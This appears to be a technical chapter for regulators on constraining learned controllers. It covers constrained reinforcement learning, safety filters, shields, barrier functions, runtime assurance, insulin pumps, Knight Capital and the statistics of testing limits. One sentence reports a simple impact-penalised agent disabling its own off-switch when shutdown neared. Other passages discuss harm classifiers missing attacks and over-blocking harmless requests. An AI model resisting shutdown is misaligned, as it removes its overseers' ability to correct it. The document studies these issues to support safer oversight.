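Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its policy to collect more. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. For the insulin controller, it has these parts:

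- The state is whatever matters about the patient now, such as glucose, its recent trend and the insulin still active in the body.
- The action is the next dose.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action.
- The reward is 1 for each reading between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 0 for any other.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number, the cost, which records harm separately from the reward. Here the cost is 1 for each reading below 54 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. Over *n* readings, the developer looks for the policy that will

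maximise E[*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*n*</sub>] while keeping E[*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*n*</sub>] ≤ *d*

E is the expected value, the average over all the patients, meals and chance events the controller might encounter. With 4,032 readings in 14 days, setting *d* to 40 would cap the average at just under 1% of readings.

Many versions give less weight to later rewards and costs, which makes the mathematics easier but changes what the limit means. If each five-minute step reduces the weight by 1%, a low reading 24 hours from now counts for 0.99<sup>288</sup>, or about 6%, of a low reading now. A regulator would need to know whether a developer's figure for expected cost is discounted this way.

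### A price that rises while the limit is broken

Instead of setting a limit, a developer could subtract a fixed penalty for each low reading, but the right size for the penalty is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot spent a great deal of time outside the safe area, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

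The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. The program maximises

reward − *λ* × (cost − *d*)

where *λ*, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on harm. After each round, the program measures the average cost and sets

new *λ* = *λ* + *α* × (cost − *d*), or 0 if the result is negative

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. The number *α* controls how fast the weight changes.

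Of the two insulin controllers compared earlier, the first has 80% of the time in range and 3% below 54 mg/dL, and the second has 72% and 0.5%. The first earns 8 points more reward but has 2.5 points more time below 54 mg/dL, so training selects it until the penalty weight on that time passes 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2. If the limit is 1% and *α* is 0.5, the weight starts at 0 and rises by 1 each round. After four rounds it reaches 4, and training switches to the safer controller. The weight then falls by 0.25 a round until it reaches 3, when training selects the first controller again for one round and the weight returns to 4.

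From then on, training repeats a cycle of one round at 3% and four at 0.5%. The average over the cycle is exactly 1%, but a developer who stopped training in the 3% round would release a controller that breaks the limit.

Real training changes a policy more gradually, but the problem remains. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that the Lagrangian method guarantees the limit only on average across training, and that nobody can average the parameters of a large language model to get the same guarantee. A regulator should therefore ask for the safety cost of the version on sale, measured after training.

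### Keeping to the limit during training

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation to stay close to the limit throughout training. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its reward and cost.
2. Estimate how small changes to the policy would affect each of them.
3. Among changes up to a set size, pick the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within *d*.
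4. If no such change exists, pick one that lowers the cost.

The program computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update, so it does not have to wait for an old one to adjust.

The predictions in step 3 can be wrong, and the paper proves a bound on how far the cost can exceed *d* after an update:

√(2*δ*) × *γ* × *ε* ÷ (1 − *γ*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *δ* is the largest change allowed, *γ* is the discount per step, and *ε* is the largest difference, across all states, in expected cost from taking one action by the new policy instead of the old. If *δ* is 0.01, *γ* is 0.99 and *ε* is 0.1, the bound is 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules nothing out here. The actual overshoot may be much smaller, but only an experiment can show whether it is.

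In the 2017 experiments, the method kept simulated robots close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. In a larger test two years later, the Lagrangian method kept closer to the limit.

### Safety Gym

The later test used OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for robots that have to avoid hazards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, combined three robots, three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of hazard to make 18 environments. The layout changed at random in every episode. Each step in which the robot did something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase, added 1 to the episode's total. The limit was an average total of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

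The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged one for 100 million, with three runs of each method in each environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, a standard method with no limit, scores 1. TRPO is another standard method.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
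| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost, while constrained policy optimisation removed only about 40%. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in harder environments. Their version also left out the 2017 version's learned forecast, which added cost when the robot was likely to enter an unsafe state soon and so gave the robot a safety margin. They warn that they tuned each method by hand and may not have got the best results from any of them.

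The robots trained with a multiplier met the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained reward, and the four-legged robot earned almost none. Earning little reward is a safe failure for a robot that can stand still. But an insulin controller could meet a limit on low glucose by giving no insulin, so its developer would also need a separate limit on high glucose.

Training also causes harm, because these methods learn about hazards by encountering them. A robot that stayed exactly at the limit for 10 million training steps would still take 250,000 unsafe ones. An insulin controller has to take those unsafe steps in a simulator.

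### What an average can hide

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimisation all limit an expected value. Suppose an insulin controller keeps 95% of patients above 54 mg/dL all the time but leaves the other 5% below it for 20% of the time. The average time below 54 is

0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 20% = 1%

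The controller meets an average limit of 1%, yet one patient in twenty spends almost five hours a day dangerously low. Other kinds of limit give a different answer:

| What the limit applies to | Example of a limit | Result for this controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Patients spend at most 1% of the time below 54 on average | Met, at exactly 1% |
| Probability of a violation | At most 1% of patients spend more than 1% of the time below 54 | Broken, since 5% do |
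| Worst tail (conditional value at risk) | The worst-off 5% of patients average at most 2% of the time below 54 | Broken, since they average 20% |
| Every step | No patient ever has a reading below 54 | Broken about 800 times in 14 days for each harmed patient |

A limit on the probability of a violation doesn't account for how bad the violation is. With a threshold of 1%, a patient who is low for 1.1% of the time counts the same as one who is low for 20%. This controller would pass if the limit allowed 5% of patients to exceed that threshold. Conditional value at risk, which comes from finance, accounts for severity by averaging over the worst cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using it for rare but severe side effects of treatment. Its drawback is that it depends on few people, since the worst 5% of a 200-patient trial is ten patients.

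A limit on every step is the strictest kind, and probably no insulin controller could meet it, because a patient may skip a meal or go for a run. Engineers therefore often allow a small probability of failure at each step. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) use this form in a survey of chemical process control and call average limits "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". But a limit on the probability at each step can miss the same harm as a limit on the average. If the low periods in the example are spread evenly, the chance that a randomly chosen patient is low at any given reading is 5% × 20% = 1%, so the controller would meet a limit of 1% per reading.

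*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the probability of leaving the safe range at any point in a run. An average limit can guarantee this if it is strict enough. If patients average at most 0.05 low readings in 14 days, then at most 5% of them can have any low readings. The reverse does not hold, as the paper notes. If 5% of patients each had one half-hour low, or six readings, the average would be 0.3. The controller would then meet the 5% probability limit but fail the average limit of 0.05.

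A regulator's limit for insulin would normally protect each patient, so a developer who trains a system to meet that limit on average should also report the share of patients who exceed it.

### Limits on part of a task

Averaging over time can mislead even for a single patient. A controller that is allowed to cause 40 low readings in 14 days could cause none for 13 days and then leave the patient below 54 mg/dL for more than three hours on the last night.

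Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address this by limiting the expected future cost from every point the system might reach. Being safe all week would not allow a controller to take extra risk on the last night. They give the example of a robot entering a narrow passage near people, where a low average collision risk over the whole journey is not enough.

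This rule makes the learning problem harder. In one of their examples, a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state where a risky action earns a reward. The limits allow the risk after one start but not after the other. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the risky action, but one with memory of the start can take it half the time. They prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large problems. With memory, their algorithm efficiently finds a nearly optimal policy that exceeds each limit by at most a chosen small amount. The proof covers problems with a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, which nobody has for a real patient.

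### Patients outside the training set

The expected cost in a constrained process is an average over the training conditions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested how much eight constrained methods depend on those conditions. The researchers trained each policy on one simulated patient for each type of diabetes and age group, then ran it on nine others. They also extended the simulation from one day to seven.

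The researchers considered a method safe if it kept glucose in range more than 80% of the time and kept a combined risk score below 5. Seven of the eight methods met both criteria on the training patients, but all seven failed both on the new patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, for example from 87% to 77% for constrained policy optimisation. The eighth method kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

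The result shows that a policy can meet its limits in training and break them for people whose bodies respond differently to insulin. Training on one patient is a severe test, and a manufacturer would use many more. Adding patients to the simulator would reduce these violations only to the extent that they resemble the people who later wear the pump.

### Limits for language models

A chatbot also fits the framework. As Chen, As and Krause (2025) explain in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the model. Safe RLHF trains one model to score answers for helpfulness and another to score them for harm. It then uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a threshold. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement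 Learning* (2026) tests a variant, but on a language model with only about 70 million parameters.

The weak point is the cost function. A glucose sensor measures the patient's glucose, while a harm score is a prediction by another learned system. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's scoring model responds more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot replied that doing so without a lockpick was unrealistic and suggested calling a locksmith. The scoring model rated this harmless reply 0.80, well into the unsafe range.

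They trace part of the problem to training on comparisons. When people compare two harmless answers, training raises the harm score of whichever is slightly worse. Twenty answers give 20 labels of "safe" or "unsafe" but 190 possible comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Their scoring model uses labels alone and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time.

Even 92% may be too low to enforce a strict limit. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and the scoring model is wrong about 8% of harmful and harmless answers alike. It will flag

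0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 99% = 8.8%

of answers, and about nine in ten of those will be harmless. A developer who trained the chatbot to bring the flagged share below 1% would mostly be teaching it to avoid harmless answers that look suspicious.

Pandit and colleagues also replace the penalty weight that changes during training with a fixed one that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that the best policy then exceeds the limit by at most *ε* if the penalty weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by *ε*. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, the weight would have to be at least 1,000. In practice they use a moderate weight and do not calculate it from the largest reward, so the guarantee does not apply to the models they trained. They also acknowledge that their limit applies to the average answer, not to each one. This lack of a per-answer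 limit matters more for a chatbot than for a pump, because people who want harmful answers search for the prompts that produce them.

A developer can also apply a limit on harm to a finished model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a program that generates several complete answers and chooses among them by weighing helpfulness against a penalty for harm. This corresponds to maximizing helpfulness under a limit on average harm. When the program steers the model word by word, the same calculation is only a rule of thumb.

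### Harms that nobody listed

None of these methods limits a harm that the developer left out of the cost. The controllers in the diabetes simulator can recommend meals as well as insulin, so a controller could prevent low glucose by constantly telling patients to eat. The simulator's designers foresaw something like this and added a cost for intervening too often. Without that cost, a controller could have met every limit while its patients gained weight.

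Critics say that constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost, since a developer can forget to include something in either. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn costs from human judgements too, and that a prohibition is easier to reuse than a goal. A rule against hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is assembling. This is a good argument for building a shared list of costs, much as drug labels accumulate known reactions. Such a list does not help with the first occurrence of a harm that is not yet on it.

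Reinforcement-learning researchers call some of these unlisted harms side effects, but the term means something different in medicine. A drug's side effect is an unwanted effect on the patient, such as nausea, and the drug can cause it whatever the doctor prescribed it for. In reinforcement learning, a side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require, such as a vase that a robot breaks while crossing a room. The policy may cause the change because doing so helps with the task, if only by saving a few steps. Retraining with a better reward may therefore remove the side effect, whereas prescribing a drug for a different purpose does not usually stop it from causing nausea.

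### Penalising change in general

An impact penalty tries to discourage side effects without a list of them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed one called attainable utility preservation. The developer gives the system some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. If *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the system could still earn on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing, the new reward is

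*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)

The sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are two, and a robot that does nothing could still earn 10 on each. Breaking a vase would reduce one to 4 and the other to 9, a total change of 7. Dividing by the do-nothing total of 20 gives 0.35, and with *λ* at 0.67 the penalty is 0.23. Walking around the vase might change each by 0.5, for a penalty of 0.03. The robot will take the detour unless doing so lowers its reward by more than 0.2.

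In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to make the system avoid a side effect that nobody had described to it. The simplest version still disabled its own off-switch when shutdown was two steps away, because it compared results only one step ahead.

The main objection is that the developer has to choose a baseline and decide what counts as change. If the baseline is the starting state, the system is penalized when a clock's hands move. If the baseline is what would have happened had the system never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might save it, collect the reward and then throw it away to cancel the change. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. For an insulin pump, however, doing nothing means giving no insulin, which is dangerous. The developer would have to choose another baseline, such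 as the dose the doctor prescribed, and would need to know that this dose was safe.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. A system that escapes shutdown gains abilities compared with one that does not, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from escaping. However, the penalty also applies to useful changes, such as those that make the system more capable of doing good.

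Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the method provides no principled way to choose *λ* for a given safety target and does not guarantee how often violations will occur. They propose adjusting the penalty during use in response to observed failures. The original penalty may make a system more cautious, but it does not set a limit a regulator could enforce.

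### What a regulator could use

A constrained training problem includes a limit, and a regulator could require the developer to file it. The filing would have to define the cost, give *d*, say which kind of limit applies, and specify the patients and period it covers. Without those details, two developers could both report a limit of 1% when one meant the average patient and the other meant every patient. The developer would also have to list the harms the cost leaves out, so that the regulator could ask doctors to watch for them.

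The filing would be evidence of what the developer aimed for, but not proof that the controller meets the limit. Training may have stopped at a bad moment, the quantity limited in training may be a poor measure of harm, and new patients may respond differently. A manufacturer could leave a margin by training to 0.5% for a legal limit of 1%, but it would need results from patients outside the training set to know whether the margin was large enough. A limit that applied only during training also would not stop a pump from delivering ten times the right dose.

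## Blocking unsafe actions from outside the learned system

A safety filter sits between a policy and the equipment it controls. It checks each action the policy proposes, lets the safe ones through and blocks or replaces the rest, much as a reactor's automatic shutdown works regardless of what the operator intended. Constrained training can reduce how often a policy proposes dangerous doses, and a filter can block the ones it still proposes.

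The filter does not depend on how the policy works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can therefore verify the filter without analysing the policy, and need not verify it again when the policy changes. This makes retraining much less of a problem for inspectors. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should increase confidence in a policy, not substitute for it.

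The simplest filter for an insulin pump is a maximum dose. It would stop a tenfold error, but not an ordinary dose for a patient whose glucose is already falling fast. A good filter has to account for what will happen next, because a system can be within its limit and have no way of staying there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. Braking can no longer prevent the crash, so the filter has to act before the car gets into that position.

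### A shield built from written rules

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a filter, called a shield, from a formal list of rules. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve with the goal of saving energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second.

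The method has five steps:

1. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always hold or what must happen next.
2. They write a rough model of the tank. It includes the possible flows but nothing about energy use.
3. A program turns the rules and the model into a game. Each second, an opponent chooses any flow the model allows and the controller chooses a valve position. The controller loses if it breaks a rule.
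4. The program finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing, whatever the opponent does.
5. In use, the shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second, which could raise the level from 93 litres to 99. Starting from 94, the tank could fill completely.

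Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some sequence of events in the model would then make a violation unavoidable, so the learned controller keeps as much freedom as the rules permit. But the proof covers only events in the model. If a worn valve let in 3 litres a second, a tank at 93 litres could overflow, and the shield would not have prevented it.

### A barrier that glucose may approach only slowly

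A shield of this kind needs a finite list of states, which is awkward for quantities that vary continuously, such as glucose or speed. Engineers often use a control barrier function for these. *Control Barrier Functions*, a 2019 survey, describes uses such as car safety systems and robots that walk across stepping stones.

The engineer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. To keep glucose at or above 70 mg/dL, the obvious choice is *h* = glucose − 70. The filter then allows an action only if

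*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *α*) × *h*(now)

where *α* is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Suppose glucose is 100 and *α* is 0.2. Then *h* is 30 now and must be at least 0.8 × 30 = 24 at the next step, so the next predicted glucose must be at least 94. If the model predicts 98 with no insulin and 8 less for each unit, a proposed dose of one unit would bring glucose to 90. The filter cuts the dose to half a unit.

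If glucose falls to 94, the lowest value allowed at the following step is 89.2, and after that 85.4. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) explains that the floor on *h* shrinks by the same proportion at every step, so it never drops below zero. A smaller *α* makes the filter stricter. At 0.1 the next reading would have to be at least 97, while at 1 the filter would allow any fall that stopped at or above 70.

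Under the definition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), this guarantee requires every state in the safe region to have at least one action that meets the condition. The function *h* = glucose − 70 fails this requirement because injected insulin works for several hours and a pump cannot remove it. A patient at 100 may therefore fall below 94 even if the pump gives no more insulin.

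A better *h* also subtracts the fall still to come. Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers the patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and half a unit is still active. Ignoring meals and the glucose the liver releases,

*h* = 100 − 20 − 70 = 10

With *α* at 0.2, the filter would allow at most 0.05 units more, since that dose would reduce *h* by 2. If a whole unit were still active, *h* would be −10. The patient's reading would look normal, but they would already be outside the safe region and need sugar, which the pump cannot supply.

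Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove that their insulin controller keeps glucose within a chosen range. The sensor measures only glucose, so the controller has to estimate the insulin in the blood and its delayed effect. The proof covers every patient whose insulin response lies within stated bounds, provided that meals and estimation errors also stay within bounds. It also requires that the patient's body can overcome any remaining insulin action when the pump is off. The model has no separate term for exercise, so a regulator should ask whether the bounds still hold for a patient who exercises.

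The controller in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* instead uses conformal prediction, a statistical check that sets a margin from a model's past errors. For example, if 95% of past forecasts were no more than 15 mg/dL too high, a filter could require a forecast of at least 85 mg/dL to be about 95% sure of staying above 70. This avoids assuming exact bounds on how the patient's body behaves, but the 95% holds only for patients like those in the past forecasts.

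Computers also check the condition at intervals, while the body or machine changes continuously. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) describes how a system can meet the condition at every check but violate it between checks. Engineers can add a margin to prevent this, but the margin also rules out some safe actions. The gap between checks probably matters more for a car than for glucose, which changes slowly.

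### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance replaces the whole controller when necessary. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor, flying nearby, was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when the jet's ground-collision system took over. It levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

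The student was the main controller in that case, but a learned policy can take the same place:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where the action would leave the system one step later.
3. If a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, apply it to a small simulated rover whose backup begins by braking. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, and braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover stops in

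0.8<sup>2</sup> ÷ (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres

They add 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for the gaps between sensors. The backup therefore takes over if the next step would leave the rover at top speed less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle.

In the traditional design, the backup then stays in charge. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the policy once a simulation shows that it will not need the backup again soon, and they retrain it in the meantime. They tried this on a simulated insulin controller they had deliberately undertrained, with a backup that could only set insulin to zero. In all 1,000 test runs before retraining, the policy proposed a dose that would have required the backup, but it did so in none of the runs after retraining.

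Training behind a filter can also make a policy worse. In another experiment, with a balancing pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced every unsafe action during training with a safe one, and the policies learned from the replacements. Those policies proposed an unsafe action in each of 1,000 test runs, while policies penalized for unsafe proposals made none. A regulator should therefore ask how a policy behaves with its filter off, because a sensor or a monitor will sometimes fail.

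The policy can operate only where engineers have shown that the backup could recover, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They widen that region for a mobile robot by switching among several verified backups. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of verifying the backup beforehand. In its simulations, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

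### Pumps that suspend insulin

Insulin pumps on the market have used simple filters for years. Early versions stopped delivering insulin when the sensor reading fell to a preset low. Later ones stop when they predict a low, which gives the insulin already in the body more time to wear off. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* gives the rules for the first two designs below.

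| Pump | Stops insulin when | Restarts it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose suspend | The reading reaches the preset low | After up to two hours |
| MiniMed 640G, with a low limit of 70 mg/dL | The reading is below 140 and the forecast for 30 minutes ahead is 90 or lower | Within two hours |
| Tandem Basal-IQ | The forecast for 30 minutes ahead is below 80, or the reading is below 70 | When glucose starts to rise |

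*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Basal-IQ on 103 people aged 6 to 72. Each used a pump and sensor at home for three weeks with automatic suspension and three weeks without. Time below 70 mg/dL averaged 4.5% (about 65 minutes a day) without suspension and 3.1% (about 45 minutes) with it. Suspension did not raise average glucose, which was 159 mg/dL in both periods. The pump suspended insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day, about five minutes for each minute of low glucose it prevented.

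The filter removed less than a third of the low readings. Some lows were probably developing before the pump could predict them, and stopping insulin cannot reverse a dose that is already working.

Zero insulin is also a poor fallback if it lasts too long, because it can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. This is one reason for the two-hour caps. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports that trials of an earlier Medtronic pump found fewer lows but slightly more high glucose. Newer systems can raise insulin as well as lower it. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis of one such system, found less time below 70 at night but no clear reduction during the day, when meals and exercise make glucose harder to predict.

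### Filters that the law requires

US law requires a filter on automated decisions in the stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that is out of bounds, or appears to be a duplicate. The rule applies whether a person, a written program or a learned policy chose the order. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* quotes the rule's aims, which include protecting other traders and "the stability of the financial system".

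The SEC first enforced its market access rule against Knight Capital, a large US broker. In 2005 Knight moved a piece of code in its order router, which broke an unused function it had left in place. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customer orders triggered the broken function. The router could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

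SEC (2013) reports that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Knight traded 397 million shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock, according to the order as quoted by Courthouse News, and had sold billions of dollars of stock it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

The SEC found that several controls were missing or did not work:

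- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in.
- Knight's financial controls could not block orders that took the whole firm past its capital limits.
- The account that received the trades had no link to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure.
- Knight had inadequate procedures for installing and testing code, and for responding when something went wrong.

Even a filter that allowed as many as 1,000 orders for every customer order would have stopped the router at 212,000 orders, which it reached in under three minutes at its average rate. Human monitoring was a poor substitute for such a filter. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that employees generally did not review such messages when they arrived.

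Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. As at Davis-Besse, the fine was small compared with the loss, at less than 3% of it. The SEC found that Knight's review of its controls mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without adequately considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A law that requires a filter should therefore also require testing it against the failures it is supposed to stop. For Knight, a tester could have sent thousands of duplicate orders through a copy of the router's output path and checked whether anything blocked them.

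Knight's router is a better precedent because it contained no learned policy. The missing controls would have used numbers already in Knight's systems, and they would have worked the same way if a neural network had chosen the orders.

### When a filter can give a guarantee

A filter can guarantee a limit if it can measure the dangerous quantity, predict how an action will change it, and fall back on something safe.

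| System | Can the filter measure the danger? | Can it predict an action's effect? | Is there a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading router | Yes, from orders and positions | Yes, for the size of a position | Stop sending orders |
| Aircraft near the ground | Yes, from height, speed and a terrain map | Yes, within tested conditions | Level the wings and climb |
| Insulin pump | Glucose yes, active insulin only by estimate | Roughly | Stop insulin for a short time |
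| Household robot | Partly | For short movements | Often, by stopping |
| Chatbot | Seldom | Seldom | Usually, by declining to answer |
| AI agent using a computer | For some commands | For some commands | Pause, if the last step can be undone |

External limits work well for doses, orders and aircraft because people have spent decades measuring them and modelling their behaviour. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Robots in homes are harder to limit this way. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain, and that a gripper may close without holding the cup it was meant to pick up.

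The fallback also has to suit the system. A car can stop at the roadside, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle at a safe height. A chatbot can almost always decline to answer, although declining may be dangerous for someone who has just taken an overdose.

Unsafe text is hard to block mainly because its harm is hard to measure and predict. The harm from a chatbot's answer depends on what the answer means, who reads it and what they do next. For example, the same paragraph about a poison might help a nurse treat a child or help someone hurt one.

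A filter can enforce some safety limits on an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, but not others. It can enforce a daily spending limit, keep the agent out of certain folders, or require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. The filter can check these rules exactly, and they hold whatever policy the agent has learned, provided that the agent cannot change the filter. But a filter that checks only spending and file operations would not block an email that revealed a patient's diagnosis.

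### Filters that are themselves learned

Developers often use a classifier, a second learned model that reads the user's request or the main model's answer and predicts whether it is harmful. It can respond to meaning, which no exact rule can do. But the classifier is also fitted to examples, so the system still relies on learned behavior, which the filter was supposed to avoid.

A classifier misses some harmful text and blocks some harmless text. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, classifiers for its Claude models stopped most attempts to get dangerous information but also blocked a small share of harmless requests. Such classifiers usefully reduce risk, but they do not give the kind of assurance that a shield gives for a water tank.

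Even small error rates produce many errors when a system is heavily used. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. If a classifier that screens requests misses 5% of the harmful ones and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it lets through 500 harmful requests and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones each day. The developer can make the classifier stricter, which blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, or train a better one, which may reduce both errors. Some users also search for harmful requests that get through. The miss rate for these users, who are the most important to stop, may be much higher than the rate measured on ordinary requests.

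Classifiers can still be worth requiring. A missed request does not always lead to harm, and a developer can combine a classifier with exact limits on what the model can do. A regulator could also set a limit on the classifier itself, such as missing no more than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests in a test set that the developer has never seen. The tester would need far more than 1,000 harmful requests to show that the classifier met this limit.

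## How much evidence shows that a limit is met

Suppose a classifier may miss no more than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. If a tester sends it 1,000 harmful requests and sees no misses, that is only weak evidence that it meets the limit, because a classifier that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass the same test 37% of the time. The tester needs a larger test to make a lucky pass unlikely, and can use statistics to calculate how large.

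### The rule of three

If each trial independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* trials goes wrong is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about

3 ÷ *n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a classifier misses none of 3,000 harmful requests, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 in 1,000. A classifier with a miss rate at or above that limit would pass this test at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a classifier that passes has a 95% chance of being within the limit, because if developers submitted only classifiers that exceed the limit, every one that passed would exceed it.

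Each miss raises the number of requests needed to support the same bound, to about 4,700 with one miss and about 6,300 with two. A classifier that misses only 1 in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the rate the limit allows, still has a 26% chance of failing a 3,000-request test that allows no misses. Its developer would do better to agree in advance to a longer test that allows a few.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

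*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers. It uses the 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
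| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

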